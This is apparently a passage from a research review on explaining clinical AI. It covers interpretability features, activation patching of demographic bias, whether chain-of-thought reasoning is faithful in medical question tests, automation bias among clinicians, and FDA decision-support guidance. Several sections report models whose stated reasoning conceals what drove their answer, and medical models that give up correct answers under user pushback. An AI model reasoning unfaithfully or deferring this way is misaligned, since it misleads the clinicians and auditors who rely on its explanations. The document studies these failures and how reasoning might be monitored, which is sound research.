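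For features from radiology reports, 88.6% passed at Stanford, 76.6% at the community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic. Only 52.5% of the features from CT images passed. This gap is partly due to the test, because Gemini judged the image features by reading the patients' radiology reports, and radiologists don't write down everything a scan shows. For example, one feature that failed was associated with later sepsis, and when radiologists looked at the scans themselves, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

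Other features are still unexplained, including an image feature associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature. The researchers covered small cubes of the scans to see where its value dropped, and traced it to the liver, the spleen, part of the small intestine and nearby veins, but they still don't know what it detects. A risk model built on the same foundation model could use this feature without its developers knowing it exists.

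Passing the naming test is also fairly weak evidence that a feature's name is right. A name can be wrong for ten of the 40 patients and still pass. The test compares patients for whom the feature is strongly active with patients for whom it is inactive. A feature that responded only to fluid in the abdomen might therefore pass under the name "cirrhosis", because the two often occur together. Holland and colleagues suggest comparing more similar patients in future.

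An explanation can be hard to interpret even when its features are named correctly. In one example, Glyph lists the features behind a patient's 75% predicted risk of chronic kidney disease. Hardened arteries contribute most, which is plausible. But a feature for low blood protein with acid build-up or organ damage lowers the predicted risk, probably because it overlaps with other features in the model. A doctor who read this list could easily conclude that low protein was protecting the patient.

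Holland and colleagues built Glyph to find early signs of disease, but some of its features would also be useful for auditing a diagnostic product. Several respond to tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery. If a diagnostic model used such features, its developer could set the drain feature to zero and see whether the score for pneumothorax fell. The RAD-DINO study came closer to this kind of audit by using a language model to pick out suspicious features in a chest X-ray model. Holland and colleagues also cite earlier work on a radiology language model in which such features were difficult to interpret.

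### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal activity by copying some of that activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small language model with public weights.

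They started with a known bias. When they asked OLMo to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, 94% of its patients were women, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the United States. To find where the model stored the patient's gender, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded the activity of each layer at the word "Male".
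2. They ran it again on a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. During this second run, they replaced one layer's activity at one word with the recorded activity and let the model finish.
4. They repeated this for other layers and words, and measured how much each replacement raised the probability of "Male".

Their score is (p* − p) / (1 − p), where p is the probability of "Male" before the replacement and p* is the probability after it. If a replacement raises the probability from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.47 / 0.94, or 0.5, because the probability rose by half the amount needed to reach 100%.

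The score was highest in one middle layer, at the end of the disease's name. Replacing the activity there at normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but replacing it at double strength made every patient male and left the rest of the description largely intact. Race was harder to change because the model represented it across several layers.

The researchers then used patching to test a clinical prediction. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, and prompted the model to predict whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "Female" than when they patched in "Male", and 8.25 points more often for "Black" than for "White". The margins of error were wide (2.2 and 5.8 points, respectively). Patching also slightly changed the correct diagnosis's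 rank in the model's list of possible diagnoses, but the researchers tried only one case for gender and one for race.

Simply writing the patient's gender or race into the request produced gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same direction, so a tester could have found this bias without access to the model's weights. Patching adds information about where the bias arises, which could help a developer remove it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports no clinical work that traces causes through a model's internal activity, but Ahsan and colleagues' experiment comes close.

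### When a model describes its own reasoning

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Writing these steps often improves the answer. The steps also read like an explanation, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that they often don't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. They describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, carrying digits from one column to the next.

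Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main claims depended on the written reasoning being faithful. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts, so the count is approximate.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by making a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a hint or altering the patient's race. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint or the race. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists other tests, which cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or reword it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step does not change the final answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

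#### Hints in medical exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one test, they added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
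| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint in the explanation | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations gave a medical argument for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the hint that led to it. Claude mentioned the hint much more often but followed it about as often as the others. The program that searched for these mentions could have missed subtle ones, so the true rates of mention may be somewhat higher.

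The hint was also unusually blunt. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and a sentence stating the correct answer is close to an instruction. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every example question was option B, the models did not start to favour B.

In another test, each model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This low rate is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because a patient with a typical disease has several signs that point to it, and a doctor might also reach the same diagnosis with one missing.

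*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 MedQA questions and found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than explanations for wrong ones. One possible reason is that models answer familiar questions from memory and add the reasoning afterwards. If so, a developer can't assume that a model with high exam scores also gives faithful explanations. The paper also found that a model can repeat the same answer even when its reasoning differs or is added after the fact, so consistent answers don't show that the explanations are faithful either.

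#### Changes to the patient

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed patient details in MedQA questions, such as symptoms or mental state, and compared how much each detail affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. GPT-3.5's explanations got a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.77. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other detail, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it.

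Demographic details seldom affected the GPT models' answers, and the models' explanations seldom mentioned them, so the explanations were fairly faithful in this respect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found much larger effects when it added a demographic description to the start of each question and left the clinical facts unchanged. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20%). The models tested included OpenBioLLM, MedGemma, GPT-4o mini, GLM 4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek. OpenBioLLM was the least stable, and MedGemma changed its answers least often on average. When MedGemma's answer did change, the new answer usually recommended more aggressive care.

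These descriptions were deliberately artificial, so the 20% does not estimate how often race or sex affects real advice. The study measured only the answers, not whether the explanations mentioned the patient's demographics. But it shows that faithfulness about demographics in older GPT models gives little reason to expect the same of a different medical model.

#### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

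Some researchers think hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short account of a large calculation has to leave things out, and the steps it does include may still have affected the answer. The paper's evidence comes from three small models and questions outside medicine. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

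The disagreement matters less to someone investigating a medical error. Suppose a prescribing chatbot renews a drug because the patient says a previous doctor called it safe for them, and its written reasoning mentions only the patient's normal blood pressure and lack of side effects. Both points may be true and may have contributed to the decision, but the reasoning omits the patient's claim, which is what the investigator most needs to know.

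### Possible uses in an unreviewed chatbot

The later phases of Utah's pilots would let software renew prescriptions before a clinician has seen the case. An explanation could then serve as a record for auditors or as an automatic check before the prescription goes out.

The full conversation is a more useful record than the chatbot's stated reasoning. If an auditor suspects that a patient's remark about a previous doctor led to a bad renewal, they can delete the remark, rerun the case several times and see whether the answer changes. This works even if the stated reasoning is unfaithful, but only if the company has kept the conversation and the same version of the model.

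Written reasoning is more useful when examined across many cases. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) sorted the sentences in models' reasoning by topic to study why medical models abandon correct answers when users object. The models gave in much more often when they spent more of their reasoning re-examining their earlier answer. An auditor could search thousands of renewals for this pattern and have a physician read the cases that show it. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an essay from MGH CLAI at Massachusetts General Hospital, also calls for tracking recommendations and outcomes across whole populations. It warns that a system could give a sensible reason in every case and still treat patients differently by insurance status or postcode.

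Software can justifiably stop a case because of the chatbot's written reasoning, but it should not approve one on that basis. If the reasoning mentions suicidal thoughts and the chatbot still recommends renewal, the software should pass the patient to a clinician. Reasoning that mentions nothing alarming is poor evidence of safety. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, a filter that searched the reasoning for mentions of the hint would have caught about half of the misleading hints given to Claude and almost none of those given to the other two models.

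A company could also design the software so that part of its reasoning has to be faithful. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. Similarly, a refill service could have a language model list facts from the conversation, such as the drug, the dose and any side effects, and have a fixed program apply the renewal rules to them. Anyone could check how the program reached its decision. The language model could still record "a bit dizzy" as "no side effects", so auditors would need to compare the list with the conversation.

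Checks on internal activity are further from use. Orgad and colleagues note that most of these methods need access to a model's weights, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. The model's developer could use them, and they mention that Anthropic examined internal activity during a safety audit of Claude. They also cite a benchmark in which simpler methods, such as rewording the instructions or retraining the model, often controlled its behaviour better than these methods did. A chatbot maker with access to the weights could try to monitor a feature for deference to the user, for example, but it would first have to show that the feature reliably predicts bad prescriptions.

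It is unclear whether any authorised medical product relies on these methods. The experiments described here used research tools and general or medical language models, not authorised devices. The FDA's public list doesn't record how a maker examined its model, so a company could have used a sparse autoencoder during development without outsiders knowing.

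## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Many arguments for explainable AI assume that clinicians who see the reason for an output will reject the output when the reason is bad. For this to work, the explanation must reflect what the model used. The clinician must also read it, recognise that the reason is bad and reject the output, even when that means more work. Researchers can test whether clinicians do this by giving them some outputs known to be wrong.

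### How reviewers miss errors without explanations

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software raised no alarm. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured how often radiologists followed wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists gave mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

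| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, these figures don't show how the radiologists would have scored alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, since the suggestions did not come from a real product. The study's researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Most mammography products probably make fewer mistakes, but radiologists might be less alert if mistakes are rare.

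*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans and again found that inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

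Errors of omission may be harder to prevent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely than before. For the tool's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This pilot study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it shows a basic limit of explanations, because readers have no mark to question when the tool marks nothing at the site of a cancer.

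Each prompt also takes time to check. The same readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more. Over 100 mammograms, that difference adds up to 15 minutes. Hospital staff have even less reason to study each alert when most are false, as with Epic's sepsis model, so they may not spend another ten seconds reading an explanation.

There is less evidence from ordinary care, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show how often they caught its mistakes.

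### Loss of skill

To catch an error, a reviewer has to be able to do the task without the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors become worse at this after they start using AI, at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to find growths during colonoscopy. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that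 had started with higher detection rates.

The study does not prove that the software caused the fall. The patients before and after differed somewhat, and other differences may remain despite the researchers' adjustments. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in eight of the later examinations and six of the earlier ones.

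Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they search, for example by getting used to waiting for the software to mark something. Zhou cites an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when the software was on.

Doctors found more adenomas while the software was running, in 44.7% of examinations compared with 36.7% without it, across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites. A centre could therefore benefit from using it and still end up with doctors who are less able to notice what it misses. Explanations would not solve this, because judging whether a highlighted fold of bowel contains a growth takes much the same skill as finding the growth.

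### The argument over the clinician in the loop

The FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon argues in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026) that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In the article's main example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

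In this example, overriding the tool is riskier and more work for the doctor than accepting its output. An explanation might make the override easier to justify, but it wouldn't remove the liability. Toro-Tobon also objects that doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, so they cannot also reliably detect the mistakes of complex software.

Many people expect clinicians to carry this responsibility. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania, including dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and healthcare administrators. When asked who was responsible if AI contributed to malpractice, with more than one answer allowed, 77% named the treating clinician, 50% the developer and 28% the healthcare institution. The sample was not representative, but it included many people who would have to deal with such a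 case.

Even an unreliable check catches some errors, which is a reason to keep clinician review, but review can also introduce new errors. At the rates in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, a very experienced radiologist would correctly rate five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions but misrate about five of the 28 with correct suggestions, so review would barely reduce the total number of errors. Review is probably more useful when the clinician knows something the software does not, as the endocrinologist may after examining and talking to the patient.

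Toro-Tobon's argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on review than to reviewing at all. If reviewers miss half the errors, a developer should not assume review will make an inaccurate model safe.

### The heat map trial

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in JAMA that tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part through an online survey. The researchers assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

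Each participant read nine descriptions of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

1. They judged two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%.
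2. They judged six patients with AI predictions. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.
3. They judged one patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The researchers trained the biased models to rely on irrelevant facts. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants in the explanation group also saw a heat map of the X-ray. For the biased models, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as those showing the low bone density common in people over 80.

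| Change in accuracy from the baseline (percentage points) | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians got about 73 of every 100 judgements right without AI, 62 with the biased model, and 64 with the biased model and its heat maps. Without explanations, accuracy fell mostly because specificity dropped, and adding heat maps did little to change this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the maps obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

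The trial can't show exactly why the maps failed, but several reasons are plausible. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heat map that highlights a bone doesn't show that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia, so the clinician would have to work that out. The participants were also not radiologists. Finally, maps from accurate models often miss the relevant area too, so a clinician who saw a strange map might reasonably have blamed the map rather than the prediction.

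Seeing the prediction may also have influenced clinicians who didn't trust it. If they had ignored the biased model, their accuracy should have been close to 73%.

Answers to an online survey don't have the consequences of a real decision, and the participants were younger than average. Clinicians who use the same product every day might eventually notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in all their oldest patients. But real shortcuts, such as relying on a chest drain that lies over the lung, can be much harder to spot.

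### Better accuracy or only more confidence

Some studies have found that explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists made diagnoses using an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of the dermatologists improved with explanations, but 20 did worse.

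A gain in average accuracy may not mean that clinicians catch more errors. An explanation that makes clinicians accept more of a model's advice will improve their average accuracy if the model is usually right, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found better accuracy but included only cases where the advice was correct, so it could not test whether clinicians would reject wrong advice.

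Other studies found that nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase could have been due to chance. Only eight of the studies in the review (16%) were rated as having a low risk of bias.

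Explanations can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 16 clinicians and trainees in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed five patients with a system called AICare and five without it. The kidney patients were at risk of dying within a year, and the pregnant patients at risk of premature birth. AICare plots how a patient's risk has changed over time, ranks the measurements behind the prediction and adds a summary written by a language model. The researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the model was wrong.

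Participants reported a lower mental workload and more confidence with AICare, but were about as accurate as without it. With sixteen people assessing ten patients each, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. Less effort for the same accuracy is a benefit, particularly for busy doctors. Greater confidence is less clearly a benefit, because a reviewer who feels more certain has less reason to look again.

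The effect also depended on experience. Senior clinicians explored the data more and used it to challenge the model's reasoning, while junior clinicians interacted with the system less and mainly used it to organise their own analysis. If this pattern holds more widely, the people most prone to automation bias are also the least likely to check an explanation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among radiology residents reading mammograms. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

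### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical language, which ought to be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

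Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their data on how often radiologists followed its diagnoses only partly support this.

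| Output | Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | No cases | 30% |

Radiologists were far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 when it was at the top of a ranked list than when it came with step-by-step reasoning. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), so they do not seem to have treated bad reasoning as a warning. These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4 made only four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step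 reasoning.

Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave little explanation. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all were wrong, though this also removed the cases in which the format mattered most.

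#### Citations as explanations

A citation gives the doctor something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own.

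Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they thought of the citations made a large difference:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

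Physicians rejected wrong answers 92% of the time when the cited evidence looked bad, as expected if explanations help clinicians catch errors. Wrong answers were dangerous when their citations looked good. Physicians had reason to trust such citations, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most physicians found a supporting source and 66% of the time when they did not.

The evidence is only suggestive because the physicians were not randomly assigned to see good or bad citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. There were also only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the broader problem the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust a system more than they should.

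*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how written explanations affect people's use of AI advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70% to 75%. Participants rejected 40% of wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of physicians in which a language model's explanations increased agreement with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

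#### Doctors who reject good advice

Doctors can also make a system less useful by ignoring correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

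Such results do not justify removing the doctor, because tidy written cases already contain the facts that someone has to collect from a real patient. They also show that a useful explanation has to make doctors more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice, rather than simply persuade them to reject more of it.

### What the trials add up to

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of them compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but it gives little support to the idea that explanations reliably help.

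Explanations had an equally mixed effect on clinicians' trust, raising it in four studies, lowering it in three and leaving it unchanged in three. Lower trust can be a good sign, since in two studies explanations reduced clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it when its advice was wrong. In three others, explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong, by making them more likely to accept its mistakes.

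Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Developers seem to test the effect of explanations even less outside research on the subject. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of imaging software and found only two that showed explanations to the people using it. None tested whether users understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

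These results are also relevant to Utah's prescription pilot, in which physicians agreed with 91% of the software's recommended renewals. If the physicians saw each recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias could account for some of that agreement. The state could test this by inserting a few unsafe recommendations and counting how many the physicians reject, as long as none of those prescriptions reach a pharmacy. Without such a test, high agreement could mean either good software or poor review.

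### What clinicians ask to see

Before Zhu and colleagues built AICare, senior kidney doctors and obstetricians told them they did not want a single risk score, because it left out how the patient's disease had developed. Clinicians who later used the system compared the reasons it gave with the patient's history. They also wanted it to suggest follow-up tests and link surprising findings to medical guidelines.

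In the Romanian survey, 84% to 91% of respondents agreed with safeguards that included testing on diverse populations, independent audits and refusing to trust a system whose outputs nobody can verify. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends examining which inputs contribute most to a model's errors and whether features such as age or race have too much influence. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that software should show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how it reaches its outputs and feel accountable for their own decisions.

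Few of these requests have good evidence behind them:

| Information | Evidence that it affects decisions |
|---|---|
| Inputs behind the output and their history | Confidence rose but accuracy did not (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty | One study found better diagnosis overall, but worse when the software expressed high certainty (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Sources or guidelines | Accuracy rose, but physicians often accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported (Chanda and colleagues) |
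| The system's measured accuracy | One study found that it increased trust (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Patient groups for whom the model often fails | Not among the four factors that researchers commonly study (Jackson and colleagues) |

Of the information that explanations lack, the model's accuracy on similar patients is perhaps the most promising to add. AICare can compare a patient's measurements with those of other patients, but this shows how the model usually treats such measurements, not how often it is right. A doctor who knew that a model missed 40% of cases in women over 80 would have a reason to doubt a negative result for such a patient, without having to interpret a heat map. To avoid relying on the doctor's memory, the clinic could require a second reading for everyone in that group, as NICE wanted for patients with black or brown skin when it recommended DERM.

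## What regulators require makers to show

A law on clinical AI can require an explanation of the reasons for a single patient's result. It can also require information about the system's purpose, training data, tests and limits, or evidence, usually from a clinical study, of how often its results are right.

In the United States, decision-support software can fall outside FDA device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA authorises autonomous devices, however, on their measured performance. European patients have a stronger claim to an explanation, mainly under data protection law rather than medical device law.

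### The American exemption for reviewable software

American law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from this definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

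1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

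The first condition rules out all software that reads X-rays, retinal photographs or, as the FDA specifies, dermatology images, and adding a heat map doesn't make such a product exempt. The third condition rules out software that advises patients directly. The later phases of Utah's pilots seem to fail it too, since no professional would receive a recommendation before the prescription went out.

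The exemption therefore mainly covers software that works from written records and tables of measurements. Readable models lose little accuracy on these inputs, so a maker who wants the exemption can often give reasons that a clinician can follow.

#### The 2022 reading

In 2022 the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, it looked at how automated the software was and how quickly the professional had to decide, because more automation and urgency made the software more likely to replace the professional's judgement and made automation bias more likely.

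Some lawyers thought the FDA had gone beyond the statute. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, King & Spalding objected to the agency's reading of "medical information about a patient". The agency limited the phrase to information that clinicians already understood and accepted as relevant to their decisions, which might exclude the output of a company's proprietary algorithm.

#### The 2026 reading

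Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The FDA replaced that version on 29 January. The new guidance is looser in several ways. For example, information no longer fails the second condition merely because clinicians don't commonly discuss it, as long as accepted sources support its relevance.

The FDA also changed its approach to software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

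Time pressure now counts mainly under the fourth condition. The National Law Review, a legal news site, noted that one passage in the revised guidance still linked it to the third, possibly by oversight. The effect for urgent decisions is much the same, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The guidance illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

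| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Finds the abnormalities in the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
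| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

The two columns differ in the urgency of the decision and the type of input, not in how well anyone understands the model. By the same logic, a sepsis alert would seem to count as a device because staff have to act on it quickly, but many hospital risk models have reached patients without FDA authorisation.

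### What counts as a reviewable basis

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers do the following:

- State the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- List the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be.
- Describe in plain language the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so a clinician can judge whether the software suits their own patients.
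- Show relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation, and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

Most of this information is about the system. Only the last item concerns a single case, and it largely covers the information the software had, not how the software weighed it. The FDA does say that clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the logic applied to the patient, for instance which guideline criteria the patient met, but it describes this as an aid.

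Suppose an opaque model predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. Its label describes the training data and a validation study, and the screen shows a warning that a blood test is missing. A doctor can use this information to decide whether the tool suits her hospital, but she can't tell why it gave a particular patient a high score. By contrast, one of the FDA's examples is software that applies practice guidelines to list treatments for end-stage kidney disease. A kidney specialist could compare that list with the guidelines.

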